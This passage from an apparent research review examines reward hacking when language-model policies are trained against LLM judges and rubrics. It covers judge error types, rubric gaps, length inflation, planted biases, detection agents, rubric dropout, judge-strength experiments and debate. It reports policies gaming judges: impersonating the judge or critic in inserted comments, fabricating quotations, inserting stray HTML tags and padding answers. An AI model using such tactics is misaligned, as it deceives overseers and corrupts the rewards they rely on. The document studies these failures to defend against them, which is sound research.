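HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provides a separate check. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score. Training with the weak judge was still better than no training, but most of the second half of the run was wasted or harmful.

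Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct, because the panel can also be wrong. Human experts marked about 3,200 medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B matched their verdicts about as well as the panel members did, with an F1 score of 80.2 compared with 79.7 to 80.9. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 criteria that a training judge had credited and the whole panel had rejected. GPT-5.4 described the judge's error in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Nearly all fell into three groups of similar size. An invented example can illustrate them, in which a parent asks how to give medicine to a child with a fever.

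In 36.0% of cases, the judge marked a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only part of it. For example, a criterion asks for both the dose and the shortest safe interval between doses, and the judge marks it as met although the answer gives only the dose.

In 34.6% of cases, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not say. For example, a criterion requires a warning that cold remedies may contain the same drug. The answer says only "always read the label", but the judge treats the warning as implied.

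In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related statement in place of the required one. For example, a criterion requires the answer to say that the dose depends on the child's weight, and the judge accepts a sentence saying it depends on age.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. All three let a policy earn credit for touching on a subject without stating the required fact. They also show that a yes-or-no question is not necessarily easy. Splitting compound criteria might prevent many errors of the partial kind, but it would not help with the other two.

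### When the rubric leaves something out

Even an accurate judge cannot correct gaps in the rubric. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the trained policy and the starting model, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

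| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers averaged 5,778 characters, nearly three times the starting model's 2,086. The judges without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many users would agree with that standard, but judges with a more neutral prompt might have preferred the starting model less often.

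The lower rating for factual correctness also needs careful interpretation, because the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by saying more. As it met more of the criteria that require content, its answers to the same prompt contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01).

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% to criteria that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should include, but they can't list every way it might mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met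 rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. As answers became longer, they met more inclusion criteria and received lower ratings, but no run changed only the balance of the rubric. A direct test would train a second policy on the same prompts with more weight on avoiding errors. If its ratings did not fall, the hypothesis would have much better support.

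HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on avoidance. On HealthBench's prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. This smaller drop fits the hypothesis but does not test it, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the prompts also differ.

The strong-judge policy's HealthBench score rose by nearly half, but of the 718 prompts with a clear majority under both methods, judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 407. A benchmark whose rubrics mostly reward including content can miss the faults that training on similar rewards encourages. This is another reason for caution about the 31% gain that Gunjal and colleagues measured on HealthBench.

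Compute limits allowed only one training run per configuration, so the confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training. Judges without a rubric preferred the starting model in all four main runs, which makes the direction of the result more certain than its size. A stronger training judge reduced the fall in overall rating from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

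### Rubrics written by a language model

*ImpossibleRubrics* tests what happens when the language model that writes a rubric misunderstands the task. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion they cannot support, so an honest answer has to acknowledge that they don't support it. One model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades the answer. The rubric counts as exploited if this answer scores at least as high as a prepared honest one and Opus 5, acting as a checker, finds a prohibited claim in it.

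One task requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero and gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%". An answer giving this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The judge had followed the rubric, so a more careful judge would not have prevented the error.

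On 150 of the tasks, the share of rubrics that were exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini's. With an added instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, the rate on the 45 hardest tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correction for multiple comparisons. Rubrics based on the benchmark's own lists of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so adequate rubrics were possible.

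The absolute exploitation rates depend heavily on the checker. With 45 rubrics, attacks and scores held fixed, the rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests involved no training. The attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training receives only the reward and would have to find the same answer by trial and error. The benchmark shows that generated rubrics can rank a dishonest answer above an honest one, but not how often a policy would learn to write such answers.

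### Adding a known bias

Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, added one known bias at a time to see how a policy exploits it. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Qwen3.5-27B scored the answers against rubrics, and a second copy of it added 0.5 to the score whenever it detected a chosen feature. The features were specific words, a specific format, phrases that bless the reader, and self-praise.

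Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. Wang and colleagues dated its onset to the first step at which two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the biased and original scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. The last column of the table gives the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in any other answer during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature tended to accompany good answers.

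| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

On both datasets, the policy exploited a feature sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers. This is probably because rewarding real quality also reinforces such a feature, so the policy produces it and receives the bonus more often. With three runs per dataset, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it persisted when the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0. The pattern also implies that a short run may not reveal a serious bias. For example, neither self-praise run showed hacking in its first 400 steps.

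The self-praise bonus did the most damage on HealthBench. The policy trained with it scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the policy trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the starting model. On the pairwise benchmark Arena-Hard, the policy trained on VerInstruct scored higher with the self-praise bonus (10.5) than without a bonus (8.5), so a benchmark with its own LLM judge can hide the damage.

### Finding the point at which to stop

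Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It can read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and narrows down the step at which the behaviour began. Over the six runs with hacking, its estimates differed from the reference onsets by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from one run. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Each run had only one planted bias. All six runs contained hacking, so these figures do not measure false alarms.

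A method from Mahmoud and colleagues needs no judge at all. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sample ten answers and calculate how much less probable the policy finds those answers when the rubric is absent:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

$\Delta$ is a per-token average. A value near zero means that the policy writes much the same way whether or not it is given the criteria. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judges' own scores peaked at or near the end of training, so they gave no indication that training should stop earlier.

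The method works because the policy can follow a rubric well when given one. In medicine, even the untrained model received a score of 0.75 from the panel when given the criteria, while no policy trained with the weak judge exceeded 0.38 without them. But $\Delta$ measures progress towards the rubric, so it cannot detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, a policy that finds an easy way to satisfy one criterion earns that reward at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by ignoring a new random subset of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, when computing rewards at each step. All the rollouts for a prompt share the same subset, because otherwise GRPO would compare answers graded on different criteria.

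On average, dropout leaves the order of the answers unchanged and only adds noise. For an answer whose weighted lead over the group on criterion $k$ is $\ell_k$, dropping each criterion with probability $f$ gives the total lead

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k \ell_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k \ell_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. At a dropout rate of 50%, both have an average lead of two points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. An answer that leads on one criterion therefore gets a less dependable reward than one that leads on several. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

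Qwen3 models were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to prompts from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Sonnet costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Without dropout, Sonnet's scores rose and then fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. The table gives Sonnet's scores in per cent, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

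| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It raised the late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than either late score with it. A developer who regularly checks the policy with a stronger judge and keeps the best version would therefore gain more from stopping early than from continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is more useful when no such check is available. It also has a limit, since dropping 60% of the criteria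 in the 8B medical run gave a slightly lower score than dropping none.

Dropping criteria separately works less well when a rubric contains redundant criteria, because a dropout rate of 50% removes both criteria in a redundant pair only about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a unit, which raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

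Most of these settings were run only once, and a repeat can change the result. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, the late score was 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than without dropout. The 2.8-point gain from grouping is measured against the lower of these two scores. In the earlier pair of runs, grouping lowered the score from 26.2 to 25.1. The gains of five to seven points in science are less likely to be due to chance than the smaller ones in medicine.

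Because Sonnet also scores with rubrics, its scores can reveal criteria that GPT-4o-mini credits wrongly, but not faults that the benchmark's rubrics omit. Dropout does not add missing criteria to the training rubric, so it mainly addresses judge error.

### Changing the rubric during training

Other researchers rewrite the rubric as the policy changes. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) argues that a rubric fixed before training cannot adapt to the answers the policy later writes. A criterion has no effect under GRPO if every rollout meets it or none does. A rubric may be too strict to separate the answers early in training and too easy later.

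*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that draws new criteria from the policy's own answers. During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers and turned the differences into criteria. For example, if one answer about careers invented a salary figure and another did not, o3-mini could add a criterion against invented figures. The resulting policies outscored those trained on fixed rubrics written by people and those trained on an overall score. The evaluation used fixed rubrics that contained none of the new criteria, so the policies could not gain from being tested on criteria added during training. However, an LLM still graded the answers against rubrics.

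*RARE* (2026) describes a more limited change. When the rollouts have saturated a criterion, the method replaces it with one that targets a remaining difference in quality. The judge then rescores the same answers before the policy is updated. The number of criteria and the maximum marks stay fixed, so rewards remain on the same scale. The method also periodically revises rubrics shared by many prompts.

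In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a second model writes the rubrics for the policy's answers, and the two models train against each other within each step. The rubric writer targets weaknesses in the answers, and the policy learns to remove them. The paper reports more stable rewards and consistent gains over fixed rubrics. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate method, trains a single model both to answer and to write criteria. The model earns reward for criteria that are valid and that distinguish between answers, and loses reward for writing too many. A fixed set of base criteria applies throughout, which limits how far the standard can drift.

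These methods could fill gaps in a fixed rubric, including a lack of criteria against errors. They also depend more on the model that writes the criteria, and a criterion can separate answers well without identifying the better one. In the ivermectin example, the rubric favoured the wrong answer by 64 points. New criteria also don't correct the grader that applies them. *EvoRubric* keeps its grader fixed, so a grader that accepts half of a compound requirement can make the same mistake with every criterion the policy adds.

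## Training experiments that vary the strength of the judge

A developer whose judge makes mistakes may decide to pay for a stronger one. Whether that helps depends on what makes a judge too weak. A judge can be weak in absolute terms, because it often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, or weak relative to the policy, because the policy has become better at the task. If only absolute strength matters, a judge that is good enough for today's policy should also be good enough for the next one. If the gap between judge and policy matters, the developer has to upgrade the judge whenever the policy improves, which is impossible once the policy is the strongest model available.

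Most training experiments cannot distinguish the effect of the judge's strength from the effect of its lead over the policy. When Liu and colleagues used larger judges, or Mahmoud and colleagues replaced a weak judge with a strong one, both increased together. Separating these effects requires training several policies with each of several judges. Suppose two policies have strengths of 1 and 2, and two judges have strengths of 2 and 3. Pairing the weaker judge with the weaker policy and the stronger judge with the stronger policy gives a lead of 1 in both runs. If the lead determines how badly training goes wrong, the two runs should have similar results. If the judge's own strength determines it, the run with the stronger judge should go better.

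### Twelve pairs of judge and policy

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Haosen Wang (2026) used such a design on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The judge never saw the correct answers, so it was in much the same position as the judge of an essay, but Wang could still use them to count the policy's mistakes.

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After initial training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first. The reward came from the judge's relative confidence in "Yes". Wang trained each pair of policy and judge with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, two to four times, without a KL penalty.

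Wang measured each judge's initial strength by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the AUC.

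A second measure records how deeply the policy hacks the judge. Wang fixed a threshold for each pair at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracked the wrong answers that passed it:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is its value before training. If a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, $h$ is 0.37. When $h$ is 1, the judge accepts every wrong answer. The last column of the table is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

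| Judge | Policy | AUC | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 | Policy accuracy, start → step 150 | Depth of hacking ($h$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
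| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | not recorded | 61% → 47% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 0.80 |
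| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |

The judges accepted more and more answers, but no pair's average accuracy ever rose more than four percentage points above its starting value, and under the weaker judges accuracy fell sharply. The judges were accepting ordinary wrong solutions. In one that the 7B Qwen judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted answers that the automatic checker had marked as wrong. The first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem in 127 of them and an arithmetic slip in 54.

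Accuracy might have stayed flat even with a perfect judge, so Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. The larger policy could therefore have improved, but the judges' rewards did not produce that improvement. The training may not have been able to improve the smaller policy much in 150 steps, even with correct rewards, although the steep falls in accuracy under weak judges still show harm. Wang also did not rule out small gains under the judges.

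Accuracy rose more in the training rollouts than in the table. With the 3B Qwen judge, the 1.5B policy's rollouts went from 51% correct to a peak of 74%. Wang found that training had mostly made the policy give its most probable answer more consistently. By step 50, accuracy on test problems had risen by 23 points when the policy sampled its answers, but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the most probable next word, as in the table. A user who samples answers would still get more correct ones, but the policy had not clearly learned to solve more problems. The same thing happened early in training when the policy was rewarded for correct answers, so it is not a sign of hacking.

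### The judge's own strength or its lead

Judges with a higher initial AUC tended to be hacked less deeply (Spearman rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge also resisted hacking better. Size predicted resistance poorly across families, though, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 against the same policy.

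Wang calculated the capability gap by converting the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy to log-odds and subtracting the policy's value from the judge's. The gap's correlation with the depth of hacking was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero. Two comparisons planned in advance also count against the gap as the explanation. In the first, the gap was 2.40 between the 3B Qwen judge and the 0.5B policy, and 1.49 between the 7B judge and the 1.5B policy. If a larger gap delayed hacking, $h$ should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5 with the 3B judge, but it took about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. The second comparison differed in the same direction, with 19 steps against 37.

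Even so, the design cannot formally separate the two explanations, because it has only two policies and, for each policy, the gap and the AUC rank the judges identically. The interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. AUC also depends partly on the policy, because Wang measured it on each policy's own answers. All four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, which suggests that a more capable policy's mistakes are harder to spot. AUC may therefore already include part of what the gap explanation describes.

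These experiments don't include a judge clearly weaker than the policy, which is the case that matters most for future models. The only judge smaller than its policy solved 58.5% of the problems, about as many as the policy did. The policy hacked this judge about as deeply as it hacked the 1.5B judge, but both values were so close to 1 that they could hardly have differed.

Other experiments suggest that the judge's own strength matters more than its strength relative to the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues found that larger policies exploited the same weak judge about as much as smaller ones did. According to Wang, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* varied the size of both the policy and the judge on creative writing and found that the judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was far larger than the policy. Creative writing is closer to the open-ended case than word problems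 are, although a conference rejected the paper.

Wang's judges were small and could not reason before answering, so they probably performed below their ability. Word problems also have one right answer, whereas essays differ in many ways. A judge that misses arithmetic slips will probably miss some wrong figures in an essay, but the experiment cannot show how well a judge better at arithmetic would resist eloquent writing with little substance.

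The training method also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also used GSM8K, but with a judge that could see the correct answer. Without regularisation, the policy fooled the judge with stray brackets and HTML tags. Penalising large gradients, which drive each update, prevented most of this, and training with a weaker judge and the penalty matched the result of training with a stronger judge and no penalty. A KL penalty also helped, although it had not in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. A different training method might therefore have avoided some of the damage in Wang's runs, even with the same judges.

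### Why average strength can mislead

AUC describes how well a judge performs on the answers a policy usually writes before training, so a judge can have a high AUC and still accept a rare kind of bad answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the policy produces each flaw by how often the judge accepts it. For example, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded in 1.2% of answers, while one that appears in 0.7% and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded in about 0.6%. The policy should therefore exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often when it appears.

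This product identified the first exploited flaw in all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. In a comparison of two judges that started from the same policies, the policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The setting is artificial because the judges compared answers with a reference, and because Lyu and colleagues trained the flaws into the policies, since they almost never arose naturally.

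Exploitation occurred only on problems the policy rarely solved, because GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. If one of eight rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 2.65. If seven of the eight earn it, each has an advantage of only 0.38. On a hard problem, a trick that passes may be the only rewarded answer in its group, so it is reinforced very strongly. The policy's ability therefore affects hacking in a way that neither the judge's strength nor the gap captures, because it determines how often an honest answer in the same group is also rewarded.

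### Weaker judges that trained good policies

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, report a success that seems to contradict Wang's results. Their judge was GPT-4o, which scored 42% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition. Their policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, started at 50% and reached 67% after training on GPT-4o's verdicts, without access to correct answers. The qualifying exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four more solved. They stopped training because of the price of GPT-4o while the policy was still improving, so the effect of a longer run is unknown.

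GPT-4o's 42% measures how well it finds integrals, but its task here was to check them, which a judge can do by differentiating the proposed answer. GPT-4o was weaker than the policy at solving integrals, but it may have been much stronger at judging them than its score suggests. Word problems have no such reverse operation, so to find out whether the children drew 31 or 41 pictures, the judge has to follow the reasoning and redo the sum.

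Simonds and colleagues also showed the judge only the final answer, so the policy could not raise its score with confident explanations, whereas Wang's judges read the whole solution. Hiding the explanation isn't possible for an essay or a piece of advice, because the judge has to assess the argument itself.

An experiment by Simonds and colleagues with an arithmetic puzzle shows how much the judge's instructions matter. A Qwen2.5 7B policy had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and another copy of the same model judged its answers using one of four prompts. The policy eventually learned to exploit three of the prompts, but with the most explicit one it did about as well as a policy rewarded by a program that checked the answers. The judge and policy were the same model every time, so neither the judge's general ability nor the difference in ability between judge and policy can explain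 these results.

A second apparent exception concerns open-ended tasks directly. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to follow instructions. They repeated the training with three judges, keeping the prompts, rubrics and settings the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the results on Arena-Hard and on PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal reasoning.

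| Judge during training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policy trained with the smallest judge was about as good as those trained with a judge seven times its size and with a leading commercial model. The policy trained with Claude did slightly worse than the others, even though Claude also graded the tests. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude, despite its general ability, was biased toward longer answers during training, and more of the policy's answers then ran into the length limit.

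The 32B judge applied rubrics that already contained much of the knowledge it needed, supplied by larger models. Zhang and colleagues distinguish criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading from criteria that assume it. To apply "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", the judge only has to find that explanation in the answer, whereas "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands" requires knowledge of the science. They also rewrote vague questions as specific scenarios and had Qwen3-235B write the criteria by comparing the policy's answers with those of stronger models.

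Four judges agreed more closely with a reference judge on criteria that contained the relevant knowledge (mean Cohen's κ of 0.72) than on those that assumed it (0.61), although the second figure comes from only 59 criteria. The judges also differed in strictness. On 100 verdicts checked by people, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed one, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. If a judge is equally lenient towards every rollout, its leniency largely cancels under GRPO, which may be one reason such different judges produced similar policies.

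The conclusion is limited because no judge was clearly weaker than the policy (Qwen3-32B is as large and from a newer generation) and training lasted only 60 steps. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, the medical policy improved until about step 250 before declining, so a 60-step run would have missed the decline. They also found that the strong judge produced a better policy from the same criteria, so judge strength still matters when rubrics are used.

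### Debate as help for a weaker judge

A developer without a stronger judge or expert rubrics can use the policy's own ability to help the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an LLM judge provides the rewards. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and the judge the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 66% of the competition-style mathematics problems. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run.

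The policy solves a problem as "Alice" and then critiques that solution as "Bob". The judge reads both the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25, so Bob gains by exposing errors that the judge would otherwise miss. Bob's critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. The correct answers served only to measure progress, except in a separate comparison run that used them as the reward.

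To track the judge's accuracy, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct answers the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84% and its MCC is 0.61. If it later accepts almost everything, including 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 72%, but its MCC falls to 0.20.

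Without Bob, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and Alice's accuracy declined after an early peak while the reward kept rising. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so at a rate of about 90% by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, only slightly higher than the 72.6% reached without debate. Training with correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the peak accuracy lost to the judge's errors. The percentage is approximate because it rests on four debate runs with different settings, three runs without debate and a single run with correct answers. The stability is more useful in practice than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key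 cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge faster. One critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more. With both the critique and the reply, the policy was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and one critique. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the reply had not helped. Because the policy was the same in each case, weakening the judge also widened the gap between judge and policy, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects either.

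Two simpler ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions side by side sped up hacking, because the judge chose between them for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy.

Debate gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every prompt, because the judge favoured length. The limit prevented this but also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors fully. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, and he learned only slowly. He learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for doing that himself, so the policy could recognise the right verdict but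 had trouble getting a weaker judge to accept it.

Debate also takes more training steps, partly because only half of each batch trains Alice's solutions. The benefit may also depend on the setup. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy but judge hacking grew worse. In mathematics, Bob can point to a wrong line, but if a nurse asks whether to accept a law school offer, Bob can make a plausible case against either recommendation. No experiment has yet shown that a weak judge would recognise the better one.

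### When judge strength limits training

A stronger judge makes the most difference when the judge must supply the knowledge or reasoning itself. Wang's judges had to redo each calculation without help, and how well they could do so largely determined how much the policy hacked them. The judge's task is smaller when it can check an integral by differentiation or follow a detailed rubric, and once it is good enough for that task, further general ability may add little. So when a judge of open-ended work lacks a fact, there is more reason to improve the rubric or provide a source than to use a larger judge. Originality and sound overall judgement are harder to write down as criteria, so the judge's own ability probably still limits how well it can assess them.

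The limit also takes time to appear. A weak judge can train a policy well as long as improving its answers is the easiest way for the policy to earn reward. The judge becomes harmful once wrong answers that it accepts are easier to find than right ones. This happens sooner if the prompts are too hard for the policy or if the policy can address the judge directly.

It is not yet known whether a growing gap in capability between policy and judge is harmful in itself. An experiment could settle this by training several large policies on open-ended tasks, with judges ranging from clearly weaker to clearly stronger than each policy, and having experts grade the results. Until then, a developer whose policy has become more capable than its judge cannot assume that the judge is still as accurate as it was in earlier tests, because the policy's new mistakes may be harder to detect than the ones in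 those tests.

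## Measured costs of producing the reward

Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one, or letting the judge reason for longer, adds compute to every rollout. A training run contains so many rollouts that a few hundred extra words per verdict can double the hardware it needs.

### Counting judgments and tokens

The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a judge writes during a run is

$$T = S \times P \times G \times J \times t$$

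$S$ is the number of training steps, $P$ the prompts per step, $G$ the rollouts per prompt, $J$ the judgments per rollout and $t$ the tokens the judge writes per judgment. A run of 1,000 steps with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt produces 1,024,000 rollouts to grade.

Liu and colleagues measured $t$ for their 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, which averaged 43.2 reasoning tokens per verdict at low effort, 200.3 at medium and 981.6 at high. The table applies these averages to the example run and assumes that comparing two answers takes as much reasoning as scoring one.

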